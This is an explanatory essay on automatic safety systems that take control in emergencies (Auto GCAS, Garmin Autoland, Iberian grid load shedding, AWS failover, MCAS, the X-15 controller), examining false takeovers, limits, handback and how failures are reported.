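Auto GCAS takes control of an aircraft to stop it from hitting the ground. It predicts the aircraft's path from its position, movement and known performance, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is close, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, which makes everything in the aircraft feel five times its normal weight. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. The pilot can override the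 manoeuvre or switch off the whole system.

The hard pull allows the system to wait. With the wings already level, and at a steady speed, an aircraft pulling out of a dive loses a height of roughly

v²(1 − cos θ) / ((n − 1)g)

where v is its speed, θ the angle of the dive, n the strength of the pull (5 for a 5g pull) and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres a second in a 30-degree dive, a 5g pull uses up about 210 metres and a 2g pull about 850. The aircraft is dropping 125 metres every second, so a system limited to 2g would have to take over about five seconds earlier. At that point many pilots would still be intending to pull up themselves.

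The trigger responds only to the flight path and doesn't measure the pilot's condition. A pilot who is still on that path at the last moment has, for practical purposes, failed, whether unconscious, disoriented or merely distracted. Few of these pilots would have saved themselves, so nearly every rescue prevents a crash that would otherwise have happened.

### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

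The designers ranked preventing collisions last among their requirements. According to Shapiro, the first was to do no harm, meaning that the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. The second was not to interfere with low flying, ground attack, air combat or close formation. Under this ranking, if the designers had to choose, they were to let the system miss a rescue rather than take over needlessly. This ranking is sensible for an aircraft that often flies near the ground and a few feet from other aircraft, where an unexpected 5g pull could itself cause a collision.

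The Auto GCAS engineers had pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up at their own limit of comfort, to find out how late a takeover had to be. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The team measured the margin the pilots left in time, whereas earlier work had used height above the ground. Lyons and colleagues found that a single equation could approximate the pilots' limit for any aircraft.

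The "nuisance budget" is their name for the gap between that limit and the last moment when a full-strength pull-up would clear the ground. A takeover inside the gap is late enough not to annoy the pilot and early enough to work. Two arrowheads on the head-up display, the glass screen in the pilot's line of sight, move toward each other as the aircraft nears the limit, so that the takeover doesn't surprise the pilot.

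### Twelve saves and some missing numbers

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of a study of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, reviewed that study and found that it had counted accidents without considering the hours flown. When Mapes added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighters occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure. He calculated that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft, and the Air Force approved it.

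By the autumn of 2010, testers had flown 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. Under the 3/n rule, this suggests that the chance of failure per pull-up is below about 0.2 per cent in the conditions tested. No controller for damaged aircraft has a comparable record.

Shapiro describes a rescue in which a student passed out during a turn of more than 8g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet while the instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, shouted over the radio to recover. With less than four seconds left, the F-16 rolled upright, pulled up and levelled off. O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the student had woken up or the system had acted. The head-up display recording showed that the system had acted, which makes this rescue better evidence than most cases in which a machine took over and nobody was hurt.

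Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with 12 saves since late 2014, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither source dates its total, so the difference may be one later rescue, and both totals may be out of date. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service was still extending and upgrading the system on its F-16s in May 2026, but gives no new count.

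These totals are reported without the number of needless pull-ups or the number of crashes in aircraft fitted with Auto GCAS. Twelve saves could therefore mean 12 out of 12 potential crashes, or 12 out of 20. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design goal based on past accidents. The figure is useful, but it does not replace a record of failures in service.

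Activations appear to be much more common than saves. Hickey's *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* analysed survey answers from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, collected shortly after the system entered service. Roughly 12 per cent of them, or about 17 pilots, said that it had activated on them. By May 2016, the Air Force had confirmed only four saves across the whole fleet. Some of the other activations may have been demonstrations or unreported rescues, but others were probably false takeovers.

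Shapiro reports that the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of its F-16s. By Lockheed Martin's count, it has already saved 13 pilots, more than forecast, and 12 aircraft. The forecast may have been cautious. The count may also include a few pilots who would have recovered or ejected anyway, or pilots may have begun to fly differently because they had the system.

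### What F-16 pilots made of it

*Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation published by Australian air safety investigators (ASASI), describes "fierce resistance" to Auto GCAS from pilots. Their resistance mattered because they could turn the system off.

Lyons and colleagues surveyed test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and interviewed 15 of them for 20 to 60 minutes each. False alarms mattered most to the pilots, who became much more willing to accept the system once they were satisfied that it would not interrupt them. They also trusted it because they had seen it work repeatedly, because the arrowheads showed them when it was about to act, and because its wings-level 5g pull matched their training. That last finding is a bad sign for learned controllers, which may use effective manoeuvres that no pilot would recognise. The Hürjet policy that rolled the aircraft upside down to recover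 from a climb is an example.

The sample was small, and it was unusual because few pilots deliberately trigger an emergency system again and again and see it save them. Several co-authors worked for organisations that had helped develop or test Auto GCAS.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study. The pilots generally liked the system and trusted it about as much as it deserved. They remained somewhat sceptical, tended to blame its faults on hardware, and saw the lives it had saved as evidence in its favour. The researchers were surprised to find that an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation. If it had, pilots would have had a reason to hide activations or switch the system off. Lyons told Air University that pilots had come to appreciate Auto GCAS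 partly because it "does not interfere very often".

Too much trust might also be dangerous. Lyons and colleagues worry that a pilot who expects the system to step in every time will fly more aggressively and use the system as a combat tool. The arrowheads could encourage this by showing exactly how much lower the pilot can go. Ho and colleagues found that the arrowheads could change how pilots fly on operations.

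A small increase in risky flying would not cancel the benefit of Auto GCAS. Suppose a fleet without the system has ten dives, all ending in crashes. If Auto GCAS prevents 98 per cent of such crashes, pilots would have to get into 500 similar dives for ten to end in crashes. The greater danger is that bolder pilots would get into situations unlike those in the accident records, and the 98 per cent figure might not hold in those situations.

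### How Autoland gets an aircraft down

Auto GCAS controls an aircraft for a few seconds. Emergency Autoland may have to control one for half an hour, choose where to go and land there. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration, it can start in three ways:

- A pilot or passenger presses a button.
- After erratic flying, the system steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. If there is no response, it takes over.
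- After a loss of cabin pressure, a separate function called Emergency Descent Mode brings the aircraft down. Autoland then makes the same check for a response.

*Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), a guide from the European aviation regulator, explains how the Autoland system picks an airport. The system looks for one within 200 nautical miles that has a published satellite-navigation approach, and weighs runway size, distance, fuel, terrain and weather. It avoids the busiest airports and, as the FAA notes, prefers those with a control tower. If it finds no suitable airport, it keeps flying and searching.

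Autoland also transmits an emergency code and a Mayday call, then pauses for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft out of the way. It then announces the airport, runway and landing time. If the aircraft arrives too high, it circles down at the start of the final approach. Autoland raises the nose just before touchdown, brakes to a stop, shuts down the engine and announces that a disabled aircraft is blocking the runway.

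Autoland depends largely on other people to keep the runway and the surrounding airspace clear. It has no information about whether a runway is closed or has vehicles or people on it. It cannot detect other aircraft or follow a controller's instructions, and it may land against the flow of traffic. If it loses the satellite signal, the aircraft flies straight ahead until the signal returns. The Air Current adds that it cannot break off a bad approach and try again. If a truck pulls onto the runway at the last minute, the aircraft will land anyway unless somebody on board takes control.

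Autoland may not work at all after a mechanical fault, when the fuel has run out, or when something blocks the flight controls. These exclusions roughly separate emergencies in which the pilot can no longer fly from those in which the aircraft itself has changed, such as United 232, where Autoland would have been little use. Garmin left out the cases it could not rehearse on a healthy aircraft.

### The argument that the worst has already happened

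Garmin's system grew out of the crash that killed the golfer Payne Stewart. In October 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure and its pilots stopped answering the radio. It flew on for nearly four hours before it spun into the ground in South Dakota. All six people on board died. Phil Straub, who now runs Garmin's aviation division, was then a software engineer there. He told The Air Current that the accident was haunting.

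Garmin began flight tests in 2014 and took almost two years to achieve a fully automatic landing. Crosswinds were especially difficult because pilots correct for them by feel, which engineers found hard to program.

Airliners had been landing themselves in fog for decades, using Category III autoland. Those systems need two or three copies of the autopilot, the navigation equipment and the altimeter that measures height above the ground, as well as specially equipped airports. Garmin thought that meeting these requirements would make its system too expensive for small aircraft, many of which use small airports.

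Garmin therefore argued that Autoland should not have to meet the one-in-a-billion target for airliners. Straub calls the loss of the pilot a "post-catastrophic" event, since passengers who cannot fly have little chance of surviving it. The US and European regulators broadly agreed, and the FAA certified the system in 2020. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would tell The Air Current which requirements they had relaxed, or how rigorous the software development had to be.

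By the earlier benefit formula, the argument holds only while the chance of survival without the system is close to zero. The King Air's flight manual supplement accordingly limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation and prohibits it in normal operations.

In the FAA-sponsored study *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) argue for a similar relaxation for putting Auto GCAS on light aircraft, also on the grounds that the alternative is probably a fatal crash. In 53 test flights, an experimental version avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents, with few needless activations, but the team found critical deficiencies in the software.

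Autopilots on light aircraft generally pull less than 2g, so an emergency system should have to take over earlier, which would annoy pilots more. The tests suggested that a system could compensate by choosing among several escape paths. LeClair and colleagues leave open what should happen after the escape. The autopilot could keep flying, return to what it was doing before, or give the aircraft back to the pilot, which would be a poor choice if the pilot were still unconscious.

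### Two conscious pilots

On 20 December 2025 a King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely. Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the aircraft was back in service the next day.

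On the way, a synthetic voice repeatedly announced a "pilot incapacitation" to controllers. But both pilots were conscious and had decided to leave the system on. Sweeney and Ali (2025), in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, at first reported an incapacitated pilot based on the recordings and later corrected the story. Flightradar24's *Garmin Emergency Autoland deployed for the first time* also needed substantial revision.

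Strictly speaking, the first real use of Autoland began with a false takeover, because the pilots could still fly. The trigger measures cabin pressure and whether anyone responds. A crew that is busy with oxygen masks, or content to let the system continue, can fail to respond, just as an unconscious crew would. Auto GCAS avoids most of this ambiguity by waiting until the flight path shows that the pilot has failed. Autoland cannot wait that long because it needs time and altitude to reach an airport.

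The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, defended its pilots, saying that they had kept every available tool in use, reduced the number of things that could go wrong in an unpredictable emergency, and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* gives the pilots' more specific reasons, which were flight in cloud, mountains and active icing. Buffalo River also pointed out that a captain may depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires.

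These reasons make sense. Pilots who have just lost cabin pressure may be in pain and may not notice that their judgement is getting worse. If they had switched Autoland off and then passed out, they would have lost some of their protection. The FAA told The Air Current that a partially incapacitated pilot may use the system, and it would be odd to require a pilot to prove incapacity first.

A pilot commenting under Ryan's article was less impressed. The commenter wrote that the aircraft spent about ten minutes crossing the mountains at 18,000 feet without cabin pressure, when a conscious crew could have turned towards lower ground and descended almost at once, and suggested that fear and poor training may have kept the pilots from taking over. This is one person's reconstruction, and the commenter admits to judging from a desk. But it still points to a real drawback of leaving the system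 on, because a crew with local knowledge may have had better options than the ones Autoland evaluates.

### Outside the safety case

The certification argument compared Autoland with having no pilot, but the relevant comparison on this flight was with two pilots who were awake and breathing oxygen.

Suppose Autoland crashes in one landing in 1,000 (an invented figure, since Garmin has not published a rate). Passengers whose pilot has collapsed would be far safer with it than without it. If a conscious crew would crash in one emergency landing in 10,000, leaving Autoland on makes their flight ten times as dangerous. But if icing, mountains and the loss of pressure raise the crew's own risk to one in 500, Autoland halves it. Whether the King Air pilots made the safer choice depends on Autoland's crash rate and their own in those conditions, and nobody on board knew either.

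The design also suited the King Air's crew badly. Garmin expected frightened passengers to be sitting in front, so it built a touchscreen that let them talk to controllers while keeping their hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button. Max Trescott, a pilot flying nearby, recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Another voice replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. Meanwhile, Autoland was broadcasting to controllers that the pilots were incapacitated, and its design made it harder for the crew to correct that false message.

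The flight manual supplement describes the system only in outline. It omits the fact that the system cannot go around and includes little about how it might fail during a real landing. Pilots who are ready to take over need to know both. Otherwise they might wait for the system to abandon a bad approach. The Air Current could not establish whether any operator had developed formal training for pilots who stay conscious.

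Straub said Garmin was learning from the event and revisiting some of its assumptions. In December 2025 the FAA was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board was gathering information to decide whether to investigate too. AIN's later account of the flight mentions no findings from either agency.

### Who answers for the landing

According to The Air Current, people would probably have blamed the pilots if the aircraft had crashed, whether or not the pilots had been given the information they needed to supervise the system. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy, explains that a machine can perform a task but only a person or an organisation can be accountable for it. Under current rules, the captain is accountable.

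The pilots can therefore be criticized for keeping responsibility for the flight while giving up much of their ability to direct it. The same facts also count against Garmin and the FAA, because they had approved a system that could engage while a capable crew was on board but had planned mainly for an incapable one.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), published three months before the flight, separates "supervised" automation, which a pilot must watch and be able to correct, from "alternative" automation, which can do its task unwatched. Garmin built Autoland to work unwatched, but the King Air crew said they were supervising it. Each side could cite the framework in its support. It makes manufacturers responsible for designing systems that are safe given the pilot behaviour they expect, and pilots responsible for conducting the flight safely. It also allows for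 flights that go beyond what designers foresaw, in which pilots must manage with whatever they have.

Garmin could let conscious pilots identify themselves to Autoland, which would then change its radio message, let them use the radio and show them what it will not do. This would help more than a stricter warning in the manual, which a frightened crew is unlikely to consult. It would fix the communication problem but not settle whether the system is reliable enough. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for ordinary use from taxi to landing, and is designing it to meet the normal safety requirements and the existing autoland standards. If capable crews start using Autoland when they are in difficulty, regulators will have reason to ask Garmin to meet more of those requirements.

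The Air Current compares the King Air's emergency system with the parachute that lowers a whole Cirrus light aircraft to the ground. Pilots argued about the parachute at first, and some used it when they might have landed normally. Cirrus now credits it with saving 270 lives, and its use is no longer controversial. But a pilot deliberately starts the parachute system by pulling a handle, whereas the King Air's crew didn't have to do anything to start theirs.

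Garmin counted more than 1,700 aircraft with Autoland at the time of the King Air flight. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports more than 2,500 by October 2026, across more than 15 models. That month Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one real activation. One safe landing alone shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of failure is below 95 per cent, so trust in Autoland still depends almost entirely on its certification tests.

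## Reports of automatic responses during real failures

Autoland and Auto GCAS handle emergencies that their engineers could rehearse. The evidence is less reassuring for automation that acted in a state its designers had not expected. Investigators or operators have described four such cases in detail: the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the AWS outage of October 2025, the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the loss of an X-15 rocket plane in 1967.

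None of these cases involved a modern learned controller. The X-15 had an early adaptive controller, and the other systems followed fixed rules. But each design depended on assumptions about what a measurement meant and which action would help. A learned controller depends on the same kinds of assumptions, which come from its simulator and reward.

### Too much voltage in Spain

The voltage in Spain rose too high, whereas grid engineers mostly worry about it falling too low. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, which lowers the voltage, while a lightly loaded line can supply reactive power and raise it. Spain's wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power, in a fixed proportion to their output. When a plant disconnected, the voltage rose because the plant stopped absorbing reactive power and because the lines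 that had carried its output were more lightly loaded.

In the half-hour before the blackout, operators responded to oscillations by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. These measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. The operators also set the direct-current link to France to carry constant power. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in less than a minute, and the voltage rose further. Bialek gives the times of the events that followed.

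| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco disconnects |
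| 12:33:21.5 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

The first plants disconnected while the voltage on the main grid was still within its limits. Near Granada it was below 418 kilovolts, against a limit of 435, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica. Red Eléctrica infers that the voltage was higher inside the Granada plant's own network, because its transformer was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. The relays that disconnected the plants were also emergency automation, and they protected the plants' equipment but made conditions worse on the rest of the grid.

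### Load shedding with the wrong emergency in mind

Load shedding then worked much as its designers intended. Red Eléctrica reports that relays disconnected about 2,000 megawatts of pumps at hydroelectric stations when the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, and another 588 megawatts at 49.3. From 49 hertz down, they also disconnected industrial customers and parts of the local networks. But customers who lose power also stop absorbing reactive power, and the lines that supplied them carry less power.

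Red Eléctrica says that the shedding raised the voltage and spread the problem into the northern half of the country. Enlit reported that the Spanish government's investigation found only that shedding may have contributed to the surge. The diagram of causes in *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing on the full report of the official European inquiry, includes the further loss of reactive absorption by both load and generators. Bialek agrees that shedding made the overvoltage worse but says the investigation found that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout.

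So load shedding worsened a collapse that was already under way. Generation really was short, and cutting demand is the right response to a shortage but the wrong response to an overvoltage. A voltage check in the trigger could have kept the relays from shedding load, but the frequency would then have fallen faster. The grid needed equipment that could absorb reactive power within seconds, and load-shedding relays can only disconnect customers.

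The direct-current link made the shortage worse. Because it was set to constant power, it kept sending 1,000 megawatts to France, about half the demand of the first block of pumps, while the relays were cutting off Spanish demand. The setting was a reasonable response to the oscillations, and it was still in effect half an hour later when the emergency system operated.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that ENTSO-E recommends modernising defence plans so that they detect rapid voltage changes and respond before the standard measures fail. ENTSO-E's panel also recommends that load shedding avoid local lines on which rooftop solar panels are sending power back to the grid, since cutting off such a line removes generation as well as demand. It wants operators to have live information about these lines and to hold regular joint drills with power producers.

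### Would a learned controller have saved the grid?

The learned load-shedding controllers described earlier would probably not have helped in Spain, however well they were trained. The reward that Huang and colleagues used in 2019 had no penalty for high voltage, and the only available action was to shed load.

A controller that could switch reactors would have had a better chance. According to ENTSO-E, only about 58 per cent of the capacity of Spain's reactors was connected at 12:32, and staff could not connect the rest in time because they had to do it manually. But a simple rule could also do this. Bialek notes that about half of France's reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. UKERC's lessons are equally conventional, and include paying attention to high voltage and making sure that power plants comply with the grid's technical rules.

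*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reproduced the mechanism on a simulated grid with 2,000 buses. In the main run, relays shed 6.6 gigawatts in half a second after the area had separated from its neighbours. Voltages at the renewable plants rose to 1.31 times normal, and nearly all the remaining generators disconnected. When the researchers instead let the plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage, none disconnected. The simulation supports the mechanism well but does not reconstruct the day's events, since the researchers had to change many settings to make the grid resemble Spain's, and the first plant disconnected after 15 seconds instead of 57.

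Researchers would need a model that reproduces the blackout, including the minute before the first disconnection, to show that a learned controller would have prevented it. Albustami and Taha report that the voltage near Granada rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts in about a minute, and that the expert panel's static models reproduce only 3 or 4 kilovolts of that rise. The panel also could not establish why most of the plants in the 928-megawatt group disconnected. A controller trained on these models could score perfectly without being exposed to most of the voltage rise it was supposed to stop.

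Albustami and Taha suggest acting earlier. Their program, which uses equations instead of machine learning, looks for single events that could start a cascade. They tested 74 events in a fragile version of the simulated grid, and the program flagged all 33 dangerous ones, along with 11 safe ones. Checking the events took 220 seconds, which is far too slow during the collapse but fast enough to warn operators beforehand. Acting earlier would mean more unnecessary interventions, since the grid usually survives a half-hour in a fragile state.

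### The AWS outage and its healthy machines

Software failures are better documented, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage of October 2025 almost step by step. DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, and AWS used software to keep the directory entries up to date. One program wrote plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three independent copies of another program carried out the plans.

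Late on 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it applied the plan, another copy applied a much newer one and began deleting old plans. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and the cleanup deleted the old plan, leaving DynamoDB with no address. The deletion also prevented any copy from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. AWS ran three copies for reliability, but this fault could only happen because there was more than one.

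The engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 in the morning, but the software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connection with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts expired before they finished, and it queued them again. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which took until 5:28.

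AWS's load balancers, which spread customers' traffic over many machines, then had problems with their health checks. These checks remove a machine from service if it does not respond properly. New servers were entering service before their network settings had reached them, so some checks failed although the machines behind them were healthy. A machine returned to service if its next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which is meant to move traffic away from a failing group of data centres. The failover took working capacity out of service, and some customers' remaining machines could not carry the load.

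AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the extra connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the servers had recovered.

Normally, removing a healthy machine does very little harm because other machines can do its work. During the outage, replacement servers were hard to start, so each false takeover did more harm. False takeovers also became more common, so a and h in the earlier formula both rose.

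Another trigger failed because it could recognise only one kind of fault. AWS's support site had correctly moved to another region, and it was designed to bypass the system that holds account information if that system stopped responding. That system instead returned invalid answers, so the bypass did not start and the site locked out legitimate customers.

AWS disabled the directory automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover. The limit works even if the automation's diagnosis is wrong, so it is a better remedy than another diagnostic rule.

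An AI agent might have noticed that the failing machines were new and had no network settings. A good language model seems capable of that diagnosis, although no agent in the SREGym trials fully explained the retry storm, a similar overload. An agent that relied on AWS's internal tools would also have been held up, because the engineers had to repair some of those tools before they could continue the recovery.

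Engineers could test this by recreating the backlog in a copy of the system and counting failed customer connections under an agent, the new limit, the old failover and no failover. The agent would have to do better than the limit, which is simple and needs no diagnosis.

### MCAS and the crews that kept correcting it

Engineers in the AWS outage had hours to find the automation that was doing harm, but the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had minutes. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to lift the nose when it is already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors near the stall. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) became too large in manual flight with the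 flaps up.

MCAS is one of the clearest examples of a false takeover. It stayed idle on nearly every flight and then took control of the trim. It was not strictly an emergency-only system, because it could activate without the pilots having failed first.

MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain trimmed it up again with a switch on the control column. Five seconds after each correction, MCAS could act again if the reading was still high. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. That crew had cut the power to the trim motor,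 which was the correct way to stop MCAS, but at their speed they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. The power apparently came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

Each MCAS activation could move the tail by at most 2.5 degrees, over about nine seconds, but the pilot's correction reset the system, so there was no limit on the total. Boeing had originally allowed only 0.6 degrees and required a high g-force before MCAS would act. It raised the limit and dropped the g-force condition when it extended MCAS to slower flight. Pulling back on the column, which stops nose-down trim on older 737s, did not stop MCAS.

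Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face the vibrating control column, conflicting airspeeds and other warnings that a bad sensor causes. Boeing had in effect estimated h from false takeovers in an otherwise normal cockpit.

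Boeing made MCAS safer mostly by changing its trigger and its limits. The redesigned system compares both angle-of-attack sensors and turns itself off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

A learned controller that relied on the same sensor could have made the same mistake. One trained on faulty sensors might have noticed that the airspeed and the aircraft's attitude did not fit a stall. Comparing the two sensors is a simpler way to detect the fault, and engineers can test it thoroughly. A learned check would be worthwhile only if it also caught rarer faults, such as both sensors freezing at the same wrong angle. Evidence that it did would have to come from tests with every warning sounding and crews who did not know what was about to fail.

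### An X-15 whose gain stayed too high

The adaptive controller on NASA's third X-15 had a different problem, because it ran throughout the flight. The X-15 flew to the edge of space and back. In thin air its control surfaces had little effect, so the controller needed a high gain, meaning it moved them a long way in response to a small unwanted rotation. In dense air the same gain would be far too strong.

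The controller, Honeywell's MH-96, set its gain by raising it until the control surfaces began a small, rapid oscillation, then lowering it a little. This kept the gain close to the highest usable value without any measurement of the outside air, and it worked well on many flights.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams lost control of his X-15 at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to NASA's record of *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. An electrical disturbance had upset its systems during the climb. Adams seems to have misread an instrument and let the aircraft drift sideways until it spun. The aircraft came out of the spin at around 120,000 feet, upside down and in a steep dive.

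The air was now thickening quickly, so the controller needed to reduce the gain. It used a small oscillation to find the right gain, but had no adequate response to a large one. A sustained pitching oscillation began and prevented it from reducing the gain. The feedback became much too strong for the denser air, the pitching grew more violent, and the X-15 broke up. The accelerations had already incapacitated Adams, who was killed.

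In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated that flight with a detailed model of the MH-96 and reproduced the aircraft's behaviour. They also designed a modern adaptive controller with a mathematical proof of stability, which the MH-96 lacked. They returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). In an MIT thesis, *Guaranteed margins and performance for an adaptive flight control system*, Dydek concludes that with modern controllers the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe "without a single exception".

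The reanalysis makes a good case that the MH-96 was a poor design by later standards. But its claim about every flight is too strong, because the researchers designed the replacement controller knowing how the accident had happened, and a proof of stability covers only aircraft and failures that satisfy its assumptions. A better controller might have prevented the spin, or at least the final oscillation, but it would not have corrected the pilot's misreading of the instrument. NASA's F-15 network also had oscillations caused by strong, late corrections, nearly forty years after the X-15.

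The modern controller is adaptive and not learned, so its success in simulation is weak evidence of how a trained neural network would perform. In a fair test of either, a separate team would choose the failures after the designers had finished, and the test would include electrical faults, actuators at their maximum speed and a disoriented pilot.

### Where the four designs went wrong

| System | Trigger | What the design assumed about the emergency | Limits | Handback |
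|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian load shedding | Frequency falls to set levels | Demand exceeds generation, and cutting demand will help | Fixed blocks of demand | None before the collapse |
| AWS failover | Health checks fail or arrive late | The machines are faulty, and healthy ones can take over | None that prevented the loss of needed capacity | Engineers switched it off |
| Original MCAS | One sensor reads a high angle | The aircraft is near a stall, and pilots will quickly correct any mistake | 2.5 degrees per activation, with repeats allowed | Pilots could interrupt it, but stopping it for good meant cutting power to the trim |
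| X-15 adaptive controller | None, as it ran throughout | A small oscillation shows that the gain is high enough | A range of permitted gains | None before the breakup |

Only MCAS and some of the AWS health checks acted on readings that were plainly false. The Spanish relays measured the frequency correctly. Better sensors would therefore have prevented only some of these failures.

A limit on the automation's total effect would have helped in two cases. MCAS needed a cap on repeated activations, and AWS's load balancers needed a cap on how much capacity they could remove. A cap on load shedding would not have saved the Iberian grid, because no action available to the relays could have. The X-15 needed a way to lower the gain without relying on the controller's reading of the oscillation.

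The value of handback depended on how much time was left. AWS's engineers could spend nearly three hours working out what to switch off. Nobody in Spain could have done anything similar, because the collapse came five seconds after load shedding started.

### Why failures get reports

These cases are a biased sample, because failures are much more likely than successes to produce a detailed report. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) explains that European rules require an expert panel to investigate every blackout of the highest severity. AWS promises a public summary when a problem affects a large share of its services or customers. If a load-shedding relay prevents a blackout, or a failover works without customers noticing, the only record may be a log entry.

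Suppose a failover system acts correctly 500 times and makes two outages worse. If only those two outages lead to public reports, a reader will find two activations and two failures, although the true failure rate is about 0.4 per cent. The published saves of Auto GCAS have the opposite bias, because the Air Force has more reason to announce a rescued pilot than a needless pull-up.

Records of near misses can also omit important details. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down because of the same faulty sensor. That crew, with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, saved the flight by cutting the power to the trim, and reached Jakarta. Indonesian investigators found that the maintenance log entry did not mention the vibrating control column or that the crew had cut the power to the trim, so the next crew took off without this information.

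Spain also had warnings that morning. Shortly after 11:00, two railway transformers near Zaragoza disconnected as the voltage rose, although the main grid was within its limits. Red Eléctrica later called this a possible prelude to what happened at other substations. Even the blackout's overvoltage was too brief to count as a voltage violation on the European incident scale, so the scale would not have recorded a voltage problem in Spain if the grid had recovered. According to an extract from the final report, republished in the Spanish blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent too high for 16 seconds, while the scale requires more than 30.

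The expert panel recommends that grid operators check every unexpected generator disconnection, including those that happen during normal operation. These checks would help operators find faulty settings earlier and better estimate how often protective automation acts correctly.

The organisations that write the reports may also have a stake in the findings. AWS investigated its own failure, and Red Eléctrica, in its account, puts much of the blame on power plants that disconnected too early or did not absorb enough reactive power. In April 2026 Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and the power companies. ENTSO-E's findings are more persuasive because experts from unaffected countries led its panel, although one member came from Red Eléctrica.

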